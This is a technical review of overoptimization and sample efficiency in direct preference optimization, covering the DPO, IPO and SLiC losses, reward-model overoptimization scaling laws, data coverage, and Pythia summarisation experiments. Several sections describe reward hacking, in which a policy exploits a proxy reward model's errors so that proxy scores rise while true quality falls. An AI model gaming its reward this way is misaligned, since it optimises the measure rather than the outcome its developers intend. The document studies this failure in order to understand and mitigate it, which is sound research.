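# Overoptimization and sample efficiency in direct preference optimization

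## DPO, overoptimization and data coverage: the background

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. DPO then adjusts the language model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

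The two-stage method has a well-documented weakness called overoptimization. The scoring model only approximates human judgement, and if the language model trains against it for long enough, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. DPO has no separate scoring model, so it is not obvious whether it can overoptimize too, or how anyone would tell. It is also unclear how many comparisons DPO needs, and the number depends heavily on which responses the comparisons contain.

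### Preference pairs and two-stage RLHF

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The data are usually offline, meaning that the whole dataset exists before training starts. The language model is written as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it produces the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Training begins from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

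To get from choices to scores, nearly all of this literature relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

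Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$, normally a language model with a single numerical output, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data. This is ordinary binary classification. The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

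$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses near the reference policy, and its scores are less reliable elsewhere.

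Developers usually carry out the second stage with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new responses throughout training. This takes a lot of memory and compute. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO adds a reward network and a value network, which may each be about as large as the policy, and that sampling slows down every step.

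### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the same penalised objective, for an arbitrary reward $r$, and lets the policy be any probability distribution at all. For a single prompt, flipping the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

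Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy with the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for any reward.

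Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, since $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, and subtraction removes it:

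$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, just as reward modelling does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

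Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the implicit reward, so DPO trains the policy itself as a reward model. Under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the implicit reward can represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry can express. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

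With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must move further from the reference to reach the same confidence about a pair. Suppose training is to raise the predicted chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ from 50%, its value when the policy equals the reference, to 90%. The argument of $\sigma$ must then reach $\log 9$, about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of producing $y_w$ rather than $y_l$ must grow by a factor of $9^2 = 81$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

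DPO is exactly equivalent to two-stage RLHF only under idealised conditions. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, list two of them: Bradley-Terry must fit the preferences perfectly, and the reward must be the true minimiser of its loss. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution. The derivation does not account for the number of comparisons, so we cannot use it to estimate DPO's error with ten thousand of them.

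### IPO, SLiC and the general loss

DPO belongs to a wider class of direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Writing

$$\rho_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

for the difference of log-ratios, the general loss is $\mathbb{E}\,[\,g(\beta \rho_\theta)\,]$ with $g$ a convex function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that three well-known methods differ, in this form, only in the choice of $g$. They require that $g$ slope downwards at zero, so that training starts off in the right direction.

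| Method | $g(z)$, with $z = \beta\rho_\theta$ | What happens as $z$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | The loss keeps falling and never reaches its minimum |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(z-1)^2$ | The loss reaches its minimum at $z = 1$, then rises |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\, 1-z)$ | The loss is zero from $z = 1$ onwards |

Later work partly standardised these losses into the forms shown in the table. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the IPO loss as $(\rho_\theta - 1/(2\tau))^2$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This matches the table's form up to a constant factor when $\beta = 2\tau$. The original SLiC loss of Zhao and colleagues differs more, because it applies the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and adds a supervised term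 to keep the model near its starting point.

The choice of $g$ matters most when the preferences are one-sided. If every rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives $y'$ probability zero. Azar and colleagues observe that this happens at any KL penalty strength $\beta$. The same problem can arise in small data sets even when raters disagree, because the few recorded judgements of a pair may all agree. If 80% of people would choose $y$ and the data set holds three judgements of the pair, all three favour $y$ about half the time. With one judgement per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

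Azar and colleagues designed IPO in response to this objection. It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed one, and the resulting squared loss has a finite target. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the odds have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. That is still a large shift, but the DPO loss on the same pair keeps falling however far the odds shift. Azar and colleagues also suggest that two-stage RLHF may suffer less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model in practice. The reward model therefore never reaches the infinite rewards that fit the data best, and this underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference.

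### Overoptimization in two-stage RLHF

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of overoptimization, before DPO was introduced. Measuring true quality at many points during training would have taken an impractical number of human judgements, so the paper replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. It defined true quality as this "gold" model's score.

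A language model produced pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of these for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against the proxy using PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

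The proxy score went up and stayed up. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ take separate values for each method, but in both formulas $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the rate at which it erodes. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and optimization past that point is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, so it was a prediction as well as a description of existing data.

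Several of their other findings bear on the questions about DPO:

- Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times did not help, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
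- Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the initial policy, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.
- PPO used up far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so KL is a poor yardstick for comparing one training method with another.

They also considered the mildest explanation, that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Under simple assumptions about that noise, selecting for a high proxy score would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. The gold score did fall, so either the proxy's errors were not independent noise or the noise did not meet those assumptions.

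The gold model makes measurement cheap and exact, but it is also the design's main limitation. It labels without noise or disagreement, so its preferences are easier to learn than those of a crowd of people, and the proxies shared its architecture. We should therefore trust the shape of the curves more than the location of the peak.

The 2022 experiments did not settle how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The KL divergence worth permitting therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When data are the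 limiting factor, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

Their theoretical upper bound does not require a reward model, so it also covers direct methods when its assumptions hold. But those assumptions are restrictive. They require the rewards of different responses to be independent, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside the data set, whereas language models clearly do generalise between similar responses. The experiments tested only explicit proxies.

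### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In the gold-reward experiment, overoptimization means that the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. DPO has no separate proxy score to use in this definition, because its implicit reward is a function of the policy and changes with it at every step. DPO training also never samples responses from the policy and scores them with the implicit reward. In PPO, this is the step at which the policy finds and exploits the reward model's mistakes.

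When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open the question of what overoptimization would look like in this setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) addressed it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They conceded that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for direct methods, so they dropped the proxy score and kept the other two quantities, the KL divergence from the reference policy and a measure of response quality that plays no part in training. They measured quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. By this measure DPO does overoptimize, with quality rising and then falling as the policy moves further from the reference.

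We can therefore define overoptimization in a way that covers DPO, as a fall in true response quality while training keeps improving its own objective, whether or not that objective involves a separate reward model. The usefulness of this definition depends on how well quality is measured, and GPT-4's preferences are themselves a proxy for human preferences.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for distinguishing overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted classifier does badly on new examples of the kind it trained on, so held-out comparisons will reveal the problem. But a policy changes which responses appear, so it can move towards responses that the data source almost never produced. Held-out comparisons from that source give very little information about those responses.

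### Sample complexity and coverage

Overoptimization may occur because the data lack the information needed to avoid it, or because existing methods make poor use of the data. Determining which requires a way to count comparisons and describe how well they cover a policy.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$'s responses, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that training returns. Let $\pi^\circ$ be a comparison policy that we want to match, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable shortfall in average reward. The sample complexity of a method is the number of preference comparisons that suffices for $J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$.

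Coverage describes how much probability the data-generating policy $\mu$ gives to the responses that another policy would produce. The coverage coefficient puts a number on it:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Huang and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is the reference policy, meaning that the starting model generated both responses in every pair. The responses in public data sets often come from other models, in which case $\mu$ differs from the reference policy.

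If the data source answers a prompt with response A with probability 0.5 and response B with probability 0.005, the ratio for a policy that always gives A is $1/0.5$, so its coefficient is 2. A policy that always gives B has coefficient $1/0.005 = 200$. A thousand comparisons on this prompt contain two thousand responses, of which about a thousand will be A and about ten will be B. A policy identical to the data source has coefficient 1, the lowest possible value. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has coefficient 50.5, almost all of it due to B.

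Many error bounds in this theory have roughly the form $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For an error of 0.1, this gives $n = 200$ for the first policy and $n = 20{,}000$ for the second. Real bounds include other factors, such as the range of the rewards and the size of the set of candidate policies, so only the hundredfold ratio is meaningful. The bounds also give only a sufficient number of comparisons, and a method may do well with fewer.

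Guarantees differ in which policy's coefficient enters the bound. A single-policy guarantee uses the coefficient of the comparison policy, the one worth matching. If that policy always gives A, the coefficient is 2, even if the model could also have learned to give B. An all-policy guarantee uses the largest coefficient among all the policies the model could represent. Since one of these always gives B, the coefficient rises from 2 to 200, even though nobody wants B. A language model can represent policies concentrated on strings that the data source would almost never write, so its largest coefficient may be so high that the guarantee is vacuous.

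An incautious method needs enough data on B because it might otherwise overestimate B's reward and choose it. Suppose that A's true reward exceeds B's by 1 and that the data set holds only a hundred comparisons, in which B appears about once. If that comparison is with A, B has a 27% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. If B wins, it has a perfect record, and a method that simply picks the response with the highest estimated reward may well choose it. To avoid such errors, the method needs enough data to correct the estimate for every response it might pick.

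The alternative is a pessimistic method, which discounts the estimated rewards of responses with little data and then chooses the response with the highest resulting value. A loses little, because dozens of comparisons support its estimate, while B's single win counts for almost nothing. These methods typically achieve single-policy guarantees, so the trained policy should never end up much worse than the data source, whose coefficient is 1. However, an excellent response that the data source rarely writes will probably stay undiscovered, because the method cannot distinguish it from a bad one that won by luck.

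The KL penalty in DPO and RLHF is a weak form of pessimism, since it discourages responses that are improbable under the reference policy, but only mildly. In the example, with the data source as reference, the policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.7, and the policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of $\log 200$, about 5.3. The coverage of B is a hundred times worse, but the penalty for always giving it is less than eight times as large. Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and propose a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster with the probability ratio.

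## A summarisation experiment in which quality rises and then falls

The main evidence that DPO overoptimizes comes from experiments published in 2024, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They varied the loss, the model size and the strength of the KL penalty, so the results show how the rise and fall in quality depends on each. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and later work with newer models has examined only some of the same questions.

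### Models, data and judge

The comparisons came from TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts in which each post has a pair of summaries and a record of which one a person preferred. Rafailov and colleagues used a version with about 92,000 pairs. They started with Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR to turn each model into a reference policy. From there, they trained each size with every combination of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 runs. Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the pairs, which took about 720 updates with batches of 128 pairs. All runs used the same learning rate.

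To measure quality, the researchers held out 256 posts from training and sampled summaries of them from each trained policy. GPT-4 Turbo chose between the policy's summary and the one in the data set. They randomised the order of the two summaries because judge models tend to favour one position. They repeated the measurement at four evenly spaced checkpoints within each run and recorded the KL divergence from the reference policy each time.

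With only 256 posts in the test set, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a dip of two or three points between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise. The evidence for a real decline is that the same pattern appears in many runs.

### Where quality peaks

For all three losses, the final win rate rises and then falls as KL divergence from the reference policy increases. Runs with a strong penalty stay close to the reference policy and achieve only part of the possible improvement. Runs with an intermediate penalty have the highest win rates. With a weaker penalty, the policy moves further from the reference and its win rate falls.

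The same rise and fall happens within a single run. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9B runs reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the epoch. The win rate then declined while the KL divergence kept rising, and the two smaller models behaved similarly. A quarter of an epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those. Training on the remaining 69,000 pairs left these policies worse. The checkpoints were far apart, so the peak is only roughly located and may have come earlier.

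At the same $\beta$, the 1B model drifted much further from its reference than the larger models did. Its win rate stayed low, and it showed signs of decline almost immediately. The 2.8B and 6.9B models did far better, and the 6.9B model was the least prone to decline. In two-stage RLHF, Gao and colleagues could vary the sizes of the reward model and the policy separately. In DPO a single network is both the reward model and the policy, so the Pythia runs cannot show which of the two benefits from the extra parameters.

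Rafailov and colleagues also looked for this rise and fall in quality beyond Pythia and summarisation. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, on Anthropic's comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and report similar trends for DPO and SLiC, the two losses for which they show results.

### How much the choice of loss matters

At equal $\beta$, DPO and SLiC performed about equally well. IPO models generally ended at a lower KL divergence and declined less in quality, and the 6.9B IPO model declined little or not at all. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' argument that the DPO loss rewards ever larger shifts in probability, whereas the IPO loss has a finite target.

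The result for SLiC complicates that explanation. The SLiC loss also stops pushing once a pair reaches its target, so if endless pushing were the only problem, SLiC should have behaved more like IPO. One difference is that the IPO loss rises again beyond the target, while the SLiC loss stays at zero. Updates on other pairs can move a pair past its target, and only IPO then pulls it back. That may be why IPO stayed closer to the reference, although the experiment did not test this.

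A comparison at equal $\beta$ also favours whichever loss moves the policy less. A developer would normally tune $\beta$ for each method, and so would care about the best quality each can reach. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct alignment methods this way, including DPO and IPO but not SLiC. For each method, they searched over at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, several learning rates, and kept the best combination.

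One of the set-ups repeats the TL;DR task with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, and uses GPT-4o to judge 500 summaries. The others use UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons on general instructions, and test the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects its win rate for response length.

| Set-up of Gorbatovski and colleagues | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | Best $\beta$ for DPO |
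|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 10.3% | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 |

On summarisation, DPO and IPO differ by one post in 500. The largest gap in the table, at 8B, is 1.4 points, and each of those scores is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points. The choice between the two methods therefore hardly matters once both are tuned. IPO probably did better in the Pythia runs because it was less sensitive to a badly chosen $\beta$, which may still be useful to a developer who cannot search for a good value.

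Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods at their peaks and did not measure how far each one falls beyond its peak. Their search still gives some indirect evidence that quality rises and then falls. In all three set-ups in the table, and in a fourth with Mistral 7B, the best $\beta$ for DPO was larger than the smallest value they tried, 0.001. If a weaker penalty always helped, 0.001 should have scored best. Noise in the scores could also have produced this result, so it is much weaker evidence than the Pythia curves. The best values also differ by a factor of more than ten across the set-ups, so a $\beta$ that suits one model and data set may not suit another.

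A larger difference appeared between pairwise and pointwise methods. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately, whatever the gap. At 8B, the four pairwise methods beat the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.1 points on average, the largest advantage among the 70 possible ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. For the 3B model, the average gap on the same benchmark was only 0.5 points, and on TL;DR the groups did not separate. The three losses in the Pythia experiment, DPO, IPO and SLiC, are all pairwise.

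Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran mathematics experiments, which need no judge model, on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Pairwise methods again matched or exceeded pointwise ones. These experiments compared losses on larger models but did not test the decline past the peak. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters because they lacked computing resources. They found that larger models decline less, which gives some reason to expect a smaller problem at the scale of current commercial systems, but a trend across three small models is weak evidence about models so much larger.

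### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for PPO, with the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. Since the formula gives zero at $d = 0$, where the reference policy already wins some comparisons, $R$ makes most sense as the gain over the reference policy. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

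$$R'(d) = a - b \log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}.$$

The second derivative is $-b/d$, which is negative when $b$ is positive, so this is a maximum. The gain at the peak is $b\,d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times $d^*$, and the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$, so small errors in the fitted constants can shift it substantially. As an illustration, raising $a/b$ from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 99. The formula would therefore be risky as a stopping rule even if its shape were exactly right.

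The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-$n$ sampling, fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence therefore supports using the square root of the KL divergence as the measure of distance, but does not distinguish between the logarithmic and quadratic forms in $d$.

The two curves differ greatly far beyond the peak. At twice the peak distance, the quadratic curve has lost the whole gain, while the logarithmic curve retains 61% of it. Closer to the peak, they are hard to tell apart. If both curves peak at the same distance with a gain of 20 percentage points, they differ by about three points at 1.5 times that distance, which is one standard error with 256 test posts.

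Rafailov and colleagues judged the formula by how closely it matched the runs they already had. It describes the rise and fall in quality well, but unlike the best-of-$n$ formula of Gao and colleagues, it has not been shown to predict new results.

### Measures that failed to predict quality

DPO training produces the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward with almost no extra computation. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. Developers routinely use accuracy to assess separate reward models, and in pre-training and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model. Either statistic would be a convenient way to decide when to stop DPO training, if it were reliable.

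Rafailov and colleagues compared ranking accuracy and loss with win rate across their checkpoints, using the held-out prompts, and found that neither predicted win rate well. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The loss was no better than accuracy at predicting win rate.

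The finding about accuracy is more informative than the one about loss. The same policy has a different loss when $\beta$ changes, and this alone could hide a relationship when checkpoints with different $\beta$ share one plot. Accuracy avoids this problem because multiplying every implicit reward by the same number leaves the rankings unchanged. It probably fails to predict the win rate because it tests the policy on summaries already in the data set, whereas the win rate tests summaries that the policy writes itself. A policy can rank the summaries in the data set correctly while giving most of its probability to other text.

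A third statistic turned out to be more useful. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one, which looks like a malfunction in a method meant to promote preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain why some fall is to be expected. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these resemble samples from the reference policy. For actual samples, the average log-ratio is

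$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

This quantity is minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the training objective, because the average runs over the reference policy's responses. It is therefore zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the two policies differ. Any policy that moves away from its reference must lower the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses.

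When the researchers plotted win rates against the square root of this divergence, the hump appeared again. Quality improved as the preferred summaries began to lose probability, then fell as they lost more. A moderate loss of probability is thus compatible with better summaries, and some loss may be unavoidable. A developer can compute the divergence from the data set without generating any text, but still needs judged samples to locate the peak.

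### Length as a partial explanation

People and judge models often prefer longer answers, and DPO can exploit this preference. Park and colleagues had earlier found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving. If exploiting length were the main cause of the rise and fall in quality, correcting for length should remove the pattern.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this with the 2.8B model, using a length correction that Park and colleagues designed for the DPO objective. The corrected model won more often when the comparison accounted for length. But its quality still rose and then fell, and at small KL divergences it did worse than the model trained with the ordinary objective. The researchers suggest that the correction may have made the decline worse.

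They also measured how strongly the implicit reward depended on length. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted the regression

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ is the fitted slope and $\epsilon$ is the remainder. They recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. It was much higher for the 1B model than for the larger two. At every size, it was also higher when the policy had a smaller KL budget, meaning a stronger penalty. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move, falls back on simple features of the data such as length.

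Some of this correlation arises because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), so a longer response has more terms. Even a policy with no particular bias towards length would show some correlation. The differences in $R^2$ between models are therefore more informative than its value for any one model.

The effect of the KL budget is also evidence that length was not the main cause of the decline. Policies depended on length most when they stayed close to the reference model, whereas quality fell when they moved far from it. Length may partly explain why the 1B model did so badly, but the fall in quality at large KL divergences needs another explanation.

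### Overoptimization or overfitting?

Whether DPO can overoptimize depends partly on the definition of overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward overoptimization as a growing gap between a reward model's scores and the true objective, and names extrapolation error as a primary cause. As the policy explores during reinforcement learning, it produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model overrates some of these responses, and the policy learns to produce more of those.

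Their evidence comes from two-stage training with a gold reward model. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that the reward model's training data would practically never have at that point. They paired responses from reinforcement learning with responses from the initial model and checked how often the proxy and gold reward models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the pairs of supported responses but only 58.1% of the unsupported pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. When the researchers assigned the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens during training, the gold reward kept rising along with the proxy reward.

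Strictly, this account does not cover DPO, which has no separate reward model whose errors could distort the policy. A decline in quality under DPO would then need another name, most obviously overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge the difference in procedure but see the same degradation. In their view, because DPO does not separate the reward model from the policy, any error in the implicit reward outside the data is also an error in the policy. They argue that the comparisons leave the policy's behaviour on unseen responses largely undetermined.

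The curves give two reasons to doubt that the decline is ordinary overfitting. Overfitting typically sets in when a model trains on the same examples repeatedly, but the weakly penalised runs began to decline within the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice. An overfitted model should also get worse at ranking held-out pairs, which is the criterion Huang and colleagues use to distinguish overfitting from overoptimization. In the Pythia runs, ranking accuracy on held-out prompts did not track the win rate, so the decline looks closer to overoptimization.

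The plots of accuracy against win rate combine many runs, so they may not reveal a relationship within individual runs, and accuracy measured on a few hundred pairs is noisy. The curves also do not establish that distance from the reference policy itself causes the decline, because small $\beta$, longer training and large KL divergence occurred together. The learning rate may contribute too. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the ratio of the learning rate to $\beta$ and found that each method showed a similar relationship at 3B and 8B. The Pythia runs kept the learning rate fixed, so those with the smallest $\beta$ also had the highest ratio, and a lower learning rate might have delayed their decline.

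The Pythia results are good evidence that DPO can overoptimize, under the broader definition that does not require a separate reward model. They are weaker evidence about whether DPO overoptimizes more or less than two-stage RLHF, because the experiments include no PPO run on the same comparisons. The choice of term still matters in practice, because a developer who treats the problem as ordinary overfitting will watch the held-out loss and stop training when it rises. In these experiments, the held-out loss did not reliably warn of the decline in quality, which became visible only when GPT-4 judged summaries written by the policy.

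## Too many parameters or too few: what each does to DPO

Researchers have explained DPO's failures in two ways that seem to contradict each other. One explanation is that the model is overparameterised. It has more free parameters than the comparisons can determine, so training can lower the loss while moving probability to responses that nobody compared. The other is that the model is misspecified. It cannot represent the optimal policy for the true reward, so training settles on a bad compromise even with unlimited comparisons.

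A language model can have far too many parameters for the preference data to determine and still have far too few to represent every policy. The summarisation data held about 92,000 comparisons, and the smallest Pythia model has about a billion parameters, or roughly 11,000 for each comparison. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token responses to a single prompt, and a billion parameters cannot set the probability of each one independently.

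### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues accompanied their summarisation experiments with an argument about overparameterisation. Give every prompt-response pair its own coordinate. A comparison then becomes a "query" vector $q_i$, with $+1$ at the preferred response, $-1$ at the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Let $Q$ be the matrix with these vectors as rows, and let $\ell$ be the vector of log-ratios $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The general loss of a direct alignment method is

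$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top \ell\big).$$

This loss depends on the policy only through $Q\ell$, so adding any vector $u$ with $Qu = 0$ to the log-ratios $\ell$ doesn't change it. These vectors form the null space of $Q$, which is enormous because $Q$ has one row per comparison and one column per possible response.

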